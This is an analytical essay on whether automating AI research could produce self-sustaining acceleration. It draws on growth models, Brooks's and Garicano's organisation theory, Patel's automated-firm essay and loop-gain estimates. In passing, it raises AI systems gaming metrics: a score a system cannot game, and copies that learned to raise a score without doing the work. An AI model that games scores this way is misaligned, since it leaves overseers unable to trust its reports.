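The growth economist Charles I. Jones, who worked on the study of Moore's law with Bloom, doubts that AI will quickly automate the last tasks, which he calls "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers invert matrices, a standard calculation, at great speed, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert". He argues that AI would have to automate the vast majority of the weak links for economic growth to accelerate. Benjamin Jones makes a related point about economics, his own field. His computer does calculations in a minute that would take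 him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

Past automation also gives a reason for optimism. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity on the same kind of task. So when machines take over a task, productivity on it grows faster from then on. If AI took over the slowest part of AI research, that part might not stay slowest for long.

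Whether AI can take over that part depends partly on whether success can be checked. Patel argues that AI research has good automatic measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements on one task carry over to others. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at much else. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel quotes, replies that somebody has to define a measure that a system cannot game, and that this is "most of the game of making AGI", meaning AI with the general abilities of a person. If Wu is right, AI could do all the work of raising a score and still leave people with the hardest task, deciding what the score should measure.

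New tools can also create new work for people. In a response to Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall looked at particle physics, where computers vastly improved some key tasks, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. People who reply that AI will automate the bottleneck assume that it takes over tasks faster than its output creates new ones, such as checking thousands of experimental results.

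AI research is hard to place in this debate. Benjamin Jones thinks a superintelligent system could speed up a field enormously if nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, but only modestly if much of the work is experiments, as in drug development. AI researchers write software, but they find out whether an idea works by running experiments, so their field belongs partly to both groups. Patel's examples suggest a similar divide. He credits GPT-6 with solving Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, but says it cannot work as his video editor.

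The experiments raise a separate dispute about scarce compute. Ho argues that software may be unable to improve very quickly unless training runs also grow, because some of the best methods show their value only at large scale. This could be true even if good ideas were plentiful and AI could do every task a human researcher does. Ho's claim depends on whether more research labour, human or artificial, can substitute for more chips.

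## How the design of an organisation limits or multiplies research

A large research staff could be underused because it lacks chips, or because its members fail to split problems into parts, avoid repeating each other's work and fit their results together. A company that could suddenly run a hundred thousand AI researchers would have to coordinate them on a scale that nobody has tried. Many economists and software engineers would expect the difficulty of doing this to limit the company's gains. But some people who expect fully automated companies think AI workers escape most of the limits on human organisations, because a company can copy them, merge what they learn and give them all the same knowledge.

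### The cost of working together

Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Fred Brooks, who had managed the writing of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the classic account of this parallelisation penalty in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Some steps have to wait for others, so extra people cannot shorten them. Brooks compared these steps with pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are involved. New members need training, which takes time from people who already know the project. People whose tasks affect each other also have to communicate.

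If everyone on a team of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, the team has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that each pair talks for ten minutes a week.

| People on the team | 5 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who have to coordinate | 10 | 1,225 | 124,750 |
| Hours each person spends talking per week | 0.7 | 8.2 | 83 |

Members of a team of five hardly notice the time they spend talking to each other. In a team of 50, each member loses a day a week to it, and in a team of 500, each would need to spend two working weeks talking every week. With a 40-hour week, the team's total time left for work peaks at about 120 people, and each additional member reduces it. Brooks's law, which Brooks admitted was an oversimplification, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

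Large organisations limit who has to talk to whom. If 500 people form 100 teams of five, the team leaders meet in groups of ten, and the ten group heads meet each other, the number of pairs who have to talk falls from 124,750 to 1,495. Brooks favoured the "surgical team" designed by the computer scientist Harlan Mills, in which one chief programmer designs and writes the program while nine others test it, build tools and keep the records. In a project of 200 people, only the 20 chief programmers then have to coordinate, which means 190 pairs instead of 19,900. A researcher with a set of coding agents now has something close to Mills's team without having to employ nine other people.

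Economists usually reduce the whole penalty to one number, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. The speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Greenblatt's guess that fifty times the staff would triple the speed of progress corresponds to a λ of about 0.28.

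Under this formula, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, finds that implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the formula, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could test many changes side by side, and so would Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

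Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and could make good use of 10,000. Each year, AI multiplies its researchers by ten, while better coordination tools double the number it can use. After one year it has 10,000 researchers and uses them all. After two years it has 100,000 but can use only 40,000. From then on its useful research effort doubles each year, and adding AI researchers faster would not increase it.

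The effect on the feedback loop depends on how quickly the coordination tools improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, Trammell's model gives the usual result, an explosion. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell does not claim to know which case applies, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question.

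He gives two reasons why simply adding chips and AI researchers would not remove the limit. Some computations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. A million AI researchers would also need a million different useful things to do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same concern, that extra researchers might duplicate each other's efforts or find the most valuable work hard to split up.

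### When AI takes over the lower layers

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a theory of why firms have layers of management. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to someone who specialises in harder ones. The firm saves on training because not everyone has to learn to solve rare problems, but managers spend time listening to the problems passed to them. If learning gets easier, workers solve more problems themselves and each manager can supervise more of them. Workers can know less and ask more often if communication gets easier.

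In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that hierarchy raised output by at least 30%, compared with lawyers in the same office not dividing up problems by difficulty. This is a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the speed-ups people expect from automating research, and the estimate comes from fitting a model, not from observing firms reorganise.

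An invented example shows what might happen when AI handles the lower layers of a research company. At first, each human worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and passes two to a manager. The manager needs half an hour for each, so can deal with 16 a day and supervise eight workers, who get through 80 problems between them. The company then replaces the workers with agents that each attempt 100 problems a day and solve 95. Each agent passes up five problems, so the manager can supervise only three agents. Together they get through 300 problems a day, nearly four times as many as before, but the company would gain nothing by adding more agents because the manager has no time to supervise them.

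If better agents solved 99 problems in 100, the manager could supervise 16 of them. But, as METR warned, a better agent's failures are probably more complicated. If each took the manager two hours instead of half an hour, the manager could deal with only four a day, and so supervise only four agents. A large fall in the failure rate would then raise the company's output by only a third.

The arithmetic also assumes, as Garicano's theory does, that workers know when they are stuck. If an agent returns wrong answers without detecting the errors, the manager has to check all 100 answers to find the five that are wrong. At five minutes an answer, checking one agent's output would take slightly more than a full working day. Once AI does the lower-level work, a company therefore gains more from agents that detect their own failures, or from problems with quick automatic checks, than from more agents.

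The economist Johan Fourie uses a related model to predict how many people research teams will need. AI makes research cheaper, so laboratories do more of it, but AI also takes over tasks that people can write down as procedures, so each piece of work needs fewer people. In the model, team size rises and then falls as AI improves, and usually peaks only when AI can do nearly all of those tasks. For fields where AI could eventually do everything, Fourie's 90% forecast intervals put the peak between 2026 and 2030, though they depend on assumptions he chose in advance. An AI company's human staff could therefore grow even while AI rapidly automates its work.

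### What the layers hide

Management layers are a form of abstraction because each one hides detail from the layer above. A compiler hides only details that programmers rarely need, but a manager's summary leaves out whatever somebody guessed was unimportant. Suppose five research teams each see a small, unexplained dip in a model's arithmetic scores, and each team leader decides it is noise and leaves it out of the weekly report. Anyone who had seen all five results might have suspected a fault in the teams' shared training data, but the director who reads the reports never learns about the dips.

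These losses multiply. If each layer passed on 90% of what mattered, a director four layers up would get 66% of it. Nobody could read every experiment log, though, and the director might still make good decisions because most of what the layers remove is noise. An organisation designer has to choose how much information to lose, and a lab whose agents produce thousands of results a day has to lose far more than a lab of fifty people.

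### Gains that waited for reorganisation

The electrification of factories gives a reason to expect a delay between getting a powerful technology and benefiting from it. Nineteenth-century factories typically had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The first owners to buy electric motors often kept this layout and used each motor to turn the shafts for a whole group of machines. According to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

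The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order they were used, and could change one department without stopping the whole plant (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judged the extra output from the same labour and capital more important than the energy that electricity saved.

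For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and David and Wright found faster growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They attribute this only partly to the new layouts. Power companies had also cut their prices in real terms, investment was high, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had pushed industrial wages to 50–70% above their level of a decade earlier, which encouraged firms to use labour better. Firms had delayed adopting the new layouts partly because replacing a factory that still worked was often unprofitable.

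David wrote about the dynamo in 1990 because economists could not see why computers had done so little for productivity. He thought it was too early to expect much, since only about 10% of the world's 50 million businesses used computers. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) later used data on individual American firms in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. They found that computers, reorganised workplaces and new products and services were complements, meaning that each was worth more to a firm that had the others. Firms that adopted them also tended to use more skilled workers.

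Firms that reorganise well may be better run to begin with, so a pattern like this does not prove that reorganising caused the gains. In *Organizational redesign, information technologies and workplace productivity*, Dostie and Jayaraman tried to correct for such hidden differences among Canadian workplaces. They found large returns to using computers, but computers and reorganisation sometimes complemented and sometimes substituted for each other, and the gains from reorganising varied by industry. The evidence for reorganisation is therefore good in factories and mixed in offices.

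An AI company has much less to rebuild than a factory owner switching to electricity in 1900. Instead of shafts and belts, it has to change its code, approval rules and job descriptions, which it can do in months. I. J. Good's successors would add that the AI could help with the redesign. But unlike the factory owner, a lab that learns how to organise people around one model may have to start again when the next one arrives a few months later.

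### The company that can copy its staff

The theories so far concern workers who take years to train and who learn mostly from their own experience. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel asks what a company would be like if all its workers and managers were AI systems that could do almost anything a person can. He argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI system will be and too little on what a company can do with software workers that it cannot do with people. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes what will happen.

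An organisation whose researchers are AIs could copy them. A company with one AI engineer as good as Google's best could have a million. It could also copy a small team that had worked well together and give each of a thousand copies its own project. Because it spreads the cost of training over all the copies, it could afford to give them deeper expertise than any person has time to acquire. It would also avoid the delay Brooks described when new team members have to be trained, because a copy already knows the project.

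Managers could also be AI copies. Patel points out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knows the company mainly through filtered reports, dashboards and meetings. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all of the company's middle managers, review every change to its code and set the strategy for every product. A central version would then combine what the copies had learned, either from their summaries or by changing its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication", with less information lost between layers of the organisation, because the systems could share their internal representations instead of putting everything into words.

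Patel also thinks an automated company would have no principal–agent problem, meaning that nobody inside it would work for aims other than the company's. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom he quotes, observes that successful companies cannot make copies of themselves because they consist of people. An automated company could evolve by copying its most successful divisions and dropping the rest. The economist Ronald Coase explained the size of firms by the cost of arranging work inside them compared with buying it on the market. Patel expects firms to become much larger than they are now if AI cuts the internal cost far enough.

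Trammell accepts part of this. New AI researchers could start with the same knowledge, and share code and experiment logs, without years of education. He expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large but not infinite jump in how many can work together productively. Copies stop being identical as soon as they do different work, and what each one learns is useful to the others only if they take the time to absorb it. If a million copies each wrote a thousand words a day about their results, each copy would have to read a billion words a day to keep up with everything. It would need summaries, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

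Patel makes a related concession in a footnote, where he wonders whether AI workers should keep communicating in small, separate symbols after all. Compressing a thought into a message can force the sender to work out what matters.

### What copying does not solve

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a lab has three reviewers check each result, and each reviewer misses one error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all three when they miss errors independently. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same errors, one in ten gets past, and the second and third reviews waste compute.

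Research can also slow down when researchers think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. Language models may have a similar problem. In October 2025, as cpwalker recounts in the essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, said that if you ask a model for its thoughts on a book chapter ten times, each answer looks reasonable but all ten are the same. Li, Oh and Li traced some of this to training in a 2026 paper that the essay also describes. The usual methods stop a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, and they proved that this also suppresses new kinds of output and proposed a correction. Trammell is hopeful as well, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a person's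 brain and could eventually build AI teams with more varied thinking than human ones.

The cost of compute also limits how many copies a company can use. Patel writes that an extra copy of a top engineer would cost pennies, but he names compute as the limiting factor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI becoming able to do more kinds of research task and AI doing the same tasks with less computation. If a lab's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, a new model that can do more but needs just as much computation still leaves the lab with 10,000. In the paper's model, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep progress growing exponentially, because ideas get harder to find. Greater efficiency alone cannot sustain that growth either if AI takes over the remaining human tasks too slowly.

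Running an excellent AI manager could take a lot of compute. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running an AI chief executive, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions. A research lab that did something similar would have to take that compute from its AI researchers or their experiments.

The hardest problem is probably knowing which work is worth doing. Patel, following Gwern Branwen, accepts that a company needs an outside measure of success to correct its internal plans, which profit and loss provide in a market economy. Without one, millions of workers in perfect agreement could efficiently pursue a bad plan. A research lab gets this correction slowly, because it may take months to train a large model to find out whether a promising method works at full scale. Shared goals also help only if they are the right ones. If all the copies of an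 AI had learned to raise a score without doing the work, they would be a worse problem than a single dishonest employee.

cpwalker argues that AI could make the choice of problems worse even while it makes research faster. The organisation theorist James March argued in 1991 that organisations which learn from results tend to get better at what they already do and neglect unfamiliar options, because returns from the familiar arrive sooner. The essay cites research by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%, and they built on each other's work less. More productive scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt AI, so the first two figures probably exaggerate its effect. The narrowing is harder to explain away, since it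 concerns the field as a whole.

Patel expects the old conflict between a company's shareholders and its managers to get worse, because the workers and managers of an automated company would know almost everything about it, while its shareholders would know as little as they do now.

### What a lab can change

A research lab can choose how many workers each supervisor has, how it reviews their work, how it divides its compute, who sees which information and what it rewards, but it cannot choose how hard the remaining ideas are.

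The span of control is the number of workers per supervisor. A lab with 10,000 agents needs four layers of supervisors if each supervises ten, and two layers if each supervises a hundred. With fewer layers, less information gets lost on the way up. But a person supervising a hundred agents has less than five minutes a day for each, which is enough only if the agents seldom need help and ask for it when they do.

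Review takes more time than people tend to plan for. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks set aside a third of a software project's schedule for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. On that schedule, a machine that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only 1.2 times as fast. A lab can save time by checking everything automatically where it has a good test, and by reserving human review for results that other work will depend on. It can also use reviewers trained differently from the agents they check, so that they are less likely to share the agents' blind spots.

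Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth in a company's research effort as the average growth in its human labour, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by how much it spends on each. If inference for research were 20% of spending and grew by 50% while the other two stayed the same, research effort would grow by about 10%. This assumes that the company already divides its money well, so that an extra dollar buys as much research whichever input it goes to. Shifting a little money between inputs would then achieve almost nothing. Reallocation helps more when a new model has suddenly made one input more valuable and the company has not yet adjusted its budget.

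Brooks admired Mills's practice of showing every team member all the computer runs, mistakes included. A lab can do the same with its agents' experiment logs, so that no agent repeats a test that another has already seen fail. But if every team sees the same early success at once, they may all drop their own ideas to pursue it, leaving the lab with one line of research instead of twenty. Keeping a few teams apart for a time causes some repeated work but preserves variety, which copies of one model lack.

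Incentives shape what people report as well as what they work on. Brooks complained that software managers often set false schedules to match the customer's preferred date because they had little evidence to defend an honest one. Agents have incentives too, because they are trained and instructed to raise particular scores. A lab that scores its agents on how many of their experiments beat the current method gives them a reason to choose small, safe changes. If it wanted bolder work, it would have to give credit for well-run experiments that fail, and someone would have to judge which failures deserved it.

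## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Good agents and a well-run lab strengthen the feedback loop in AI research, while bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas weaken it. Economists summarise the balance between these forces in a single number, the loop gain. If it is above one, progress keeps accelerating without further outside help. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop gain is currently below one but rising. Their estimate is so rough that replacing one input with another published figure can move it above one.

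### Progress with a fixed research staff

The calculation starts from an equation that the growth economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. For AI, it relates algorithmic efficiency (*A*) to research effort (*R*), which at first consists only of human work:

improvement per year = *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>

As before, λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way. The other exponent, φ (phi), sets how past progress affects the size of the next improvement. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the improvement as a share of the efficiency already reached:

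growth rate = *R*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>1−φ</sup>

If research effort is constant, so is the top of this fraction, and how the growth rate changes depends on φ. The growth rates below are invented and all start at 40% a year.

| Efficiency reached | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 (growth fades) | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| φ = 1 (growth is steady) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| φ = 1.5 (growth accelerates) | 40% | 80% | 160% |

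Bloom and colleagues measured a slowdown in fields from farming to computer chips, which corresponds to a φ well below one. Studies of software, including AI, also find that without some extra feedback, φ is too low for growth to accelerate. Growth has therefore stayed fairly steady only because research effort kept growing.

When growth is steady, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, then 3<sup>λ</sup> equals 3<sup>1−φ</sup>, so the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is 1. If efficiency instead quadruples each time research effort doubles, the ratio is 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, so anyone who knows the two growth rates can estimate it without knowing λ or φ.

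### Letting better models do research

Now suppose that better models add to research effort, and that a lab raises its algorithmic efficiency by 1% while its staff and chips stay the same. The next model is slightly more capable, which raises research effort by, say, *x*%. The yearly improvement then rises by φ% because of the higher efficiency and by another λ*x*% because of the extra research effort. But efficiency itself is now 1% higher, so the growth rate rises only if the yearly improvement has gone up by more than 1%:

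φ + λ*x* > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives

λ/(1 − φ) × *x* > 1

The first part is the return to research. The value of *x* depends on how much capability a lab gets from higher efficiency, which we can call the capability response, and on how much research effort it gets from higher capability, the research response. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

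return to research × research response × capability response > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain. A value above one today does not guarantee that acceleration will last, because all three numbers can change. The capability response, for example, changes during a growth spurt.

### The estimate

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research using an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, since staff and chips have both grown about that fast. The return is therefore 1, so a 1% gain in efficiency has to bring in at least 1% more research effort to sustain the loop.

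They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They find that, across models, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points, or 4.5 points per doubling (a slope of 6.5 in their formula). They assume that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as 1% more compute. If a gain of 0.065 points has to raise research effort by 1%, a gain of one point has to raise it by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

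Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

Nobody has measured the research response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from what engineers report. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. This gives a loop gain of about 0.6.

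A loop gain of 0.6 is still a lot of feedback. On these figures, each gain in efficiency brings a further gain 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of more than twice the original gain. If staff and chips kept growing as before, growth in algorithmic efficiency could eventually rise from threefold a year to more than tenfold, then level off. This calculation is not in the paper. People living through the rise would find it hard to distinguish from a self-sustaining acceleration.

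Burtsev, who independently derived a closely related condition, warns that a lab may look no different just after crossing the threshold, because each gain has to go through a whole development cycle before it produces the next. With a loop gain of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small head start grows by at most 20% every half year.

### Changing the inputs

The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to growth rates they did not use. It keeps their capability response and their estimate of 9% per point throughout.

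| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | What one ECI point must add to research effort | Loop gain at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.48 | 32% | 0.3 |

The return is 2.1 in the middle row because growing tenfold takes 2.1 times as many doublings as growing threefold. The answer to whether the loop can sustain itself changes when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, but his 80% range of two- to fiftyfold includes values on both sides of that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list lower estimates, including 3.5-fold for the whole training process. By one measure they cite, the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or only about 2.5-fold a year.

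The bottom row is possible because labs have begun to use far more compute to run AI researchers, as OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share for coding models suggests. But it is probably too pessimistic, because the return to research equals the ratio of the two growth rates only when progress is steady. If research effort has just jumped, efficiency has not had time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues used the slower growth in staff and chips partly because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

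The middle row is also less convincing than it looks, because its inputs are hard to reconcile. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, that is about three doublings a year, or roughly ninefold growth. Training compute alone grew four- to fivefold a year over the longer run, which leaves only about a doubling a year for algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency had also grown tenfold a year, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year.

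Accepting the tenfold estimate therefore means lowering the capability response. If training compute grew 4.5-fold and efficiency tenfold, each doubling of effective compute added only about 2.5 points. One point would then have to add about 13% to research effort for the loop to sustain itself, and at 9% it would again fall short. The tenfold estimate makes the loop self-sustaining only if training compute has almost stopped growing. That is hard to rule out, because companies have disclosed little about training compute since 2024.

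The capability response of 4.5 points per doubling may be too high. Newer models tend to have better recipes as well as more compute, so some of the gains in a simple comparison of models may come from the recipes rather than compute.

Compute and efficiency might not be interchangeable either. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better recipe helps only if the training run is large enough to use it. In that case, if training compute stopped growing, better recipes would eventually stop improving capability. But researchers may have found recipes that suit large runs because runs kept getting larger, and a lab with fixed compute might look for, and find, recipes that suit small ones.

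### How much research a better model adds

In a note about the paper, two of the Cunningham et al. researchers say the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain one in the loop. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% a point over the same 16 points. Output figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in a post listed in METR's *Notes* that this implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

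Research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because experiments need compute too. If pay is a third of research costs and a lab's spending is well balanced, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. That is a 3% rise per ECI point, a fifth of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

There are also reasons to think that 9% is too low. It is an average over more than a year, whereas the loop depends on what the latest point adds. Suppose that productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four. The early points would have added about 6% each and the recent ones about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the research response is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. By November, Anthropic staff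 were claiming about a twelvefold gain from an unreleased model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the research response without relying on self-reported productivity. A lab can get more AI research by running more copies of a model or by using a better model. Evidence from 2023 implies that one ECI point is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. If a lab divides its money well, 1% more copies should raise research effort by 1% multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running them. If that share were 10%, one ECI point would add only 1.5–3% to research effort. For one point to add 15%, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, even using the higher figure. Using the lower figure, its whole budget would not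 quite be enough. The 2023 evidence is old, and labs do not publish the share, but the estimate gives a reason to expect the loop to strengthen as labs spend more on inference.

METR tested AI systems as researchers on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found weak returns to running them for longer. Human contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 worth of human work.

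METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR calculated that the budget at which each agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement was at most $3,300. With a bigger budget, human workers would achieve more for the same money.

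Spending ten times as much on these agents would have achieved little, so running more copies could not have sustained a feedback loop. But contestants had already found most of the easy improvements, and a model that can identify further improvements would do better than one that searches for longer. The models in the test were also weaker than those released by November 2026.

### If AI did all the research

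Eth and Davidson sidestep the research response by assuming that AI already does all of the work. Their Forethought report counts software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research. Every doubling of software therefore doubles research effort, and the loop accelerates if the return to research is above one. In their toy example of AI researchers writing papers, the return is about 0.6 if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and 1.7 if it takes one and a half times as many.

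They collected estimates from several areas of computing. For image recognition the central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for finding the best plan within set limits), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, they divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees, which gives 4. They warn against putting much trust in that figure.

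Most of these estimates measure training efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that better tools and faster ways of running models might double the return, and that new abilities might double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments, and the supply is fixed in the scenario they consider.

The cut is a judgement, but it partly answers Ho's objection that such estimates attribute to researchers progress that may have come from compute. Cunningham and colleagues address the same problem by counting compute as part of research effort, which is one reason their return is only 1.

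Software would improve much faster with a return well above one than with a return just below it. Suppose that software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. With a return of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in the first year before slowing further. With a return of 3, they take 19, 12 and 8 days. Even the thirtyfold improvement in the slower case would very roughly match the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in early 2025, which included gains from hardware growth.

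### When revenue buys compute

The analysis so far has held compute fixed, but better AI earns money that pays for more chips, and it can also speed up chip research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both effects. In the model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

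In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made output infinite (a mathematical singularity) within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the gains from separate feedback loops can be added together. Acceleration sustains itself if the total gain from algorithms, from buying more training compute, and from smaller loops such as extra experiment compute is above one. Loops that would each fade on their own can therefore sustain acceleration together.

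They do not estimate the revenue loop, but their sources allow a rough guess. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled while the top ECI score has risen by 14 points, so revenue has grown about 8% per point. If all of that growth came from better models, 1% more training compute would raise revenue by about 0.5%, and a company that increased its compute spending in proportion would buy 0.5% more compute. Adding this 0.5 to the earlier 0.6 gives a total just above one, even before counting any chips the company buys for experiments.

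This guess is generous because revenue also grows as customers gradually adopt existing products, and AI companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money. More importantly, one company can get more chips by outbidding others, but the world as a whole has to make more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives who expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over the next three years. If the index kept rising at its current pace, the gain from this loop across the whole economy would be about 0.001 instead of 0.5. The revenue loop could therefore be strong at a leading AI company but negligible for the economy, and it would weaken as AI companies bought a larger share of the world's chips.

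Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated the relevant research: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The software loop is the quickest but the least likely to sustain itself.

Links between companies can work like links between industries. In Burtsev's model, labs learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose a gain at either of two labs brings 0.6 times as much further progress at that lab and 0.5 times as much at the other. Neither lab could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a loop gain of 1.1. Estimates from a single company can therefore miss an acceleration in the whole field.

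Burtsev also includes the share of each potential gain that survives the lab's own process, from checking results to training the next model. If a lab kept half of its potential gains and had a loop gain of 0.8, keeping 70% would raise the loop gain to 1.12 with the same model. A company with slow reviews or too few experiments could therefore be below the threshold while a better-organised competitor with the same AI was above it.

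### Faster AI research without a faster economy

The loop only requires AI to be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate for years without AI getting better any faster at managing a hospital or a building site.

In an invented example, efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third. The gain from each doubling, on some measure of broad capability, falls from four points in the first year to two in the second and 1.3 in the third, perhaps because the remaining skills need data that nobody has collected. Broad capability therefore rises by about four points every year, even though efficiency is accelerating.

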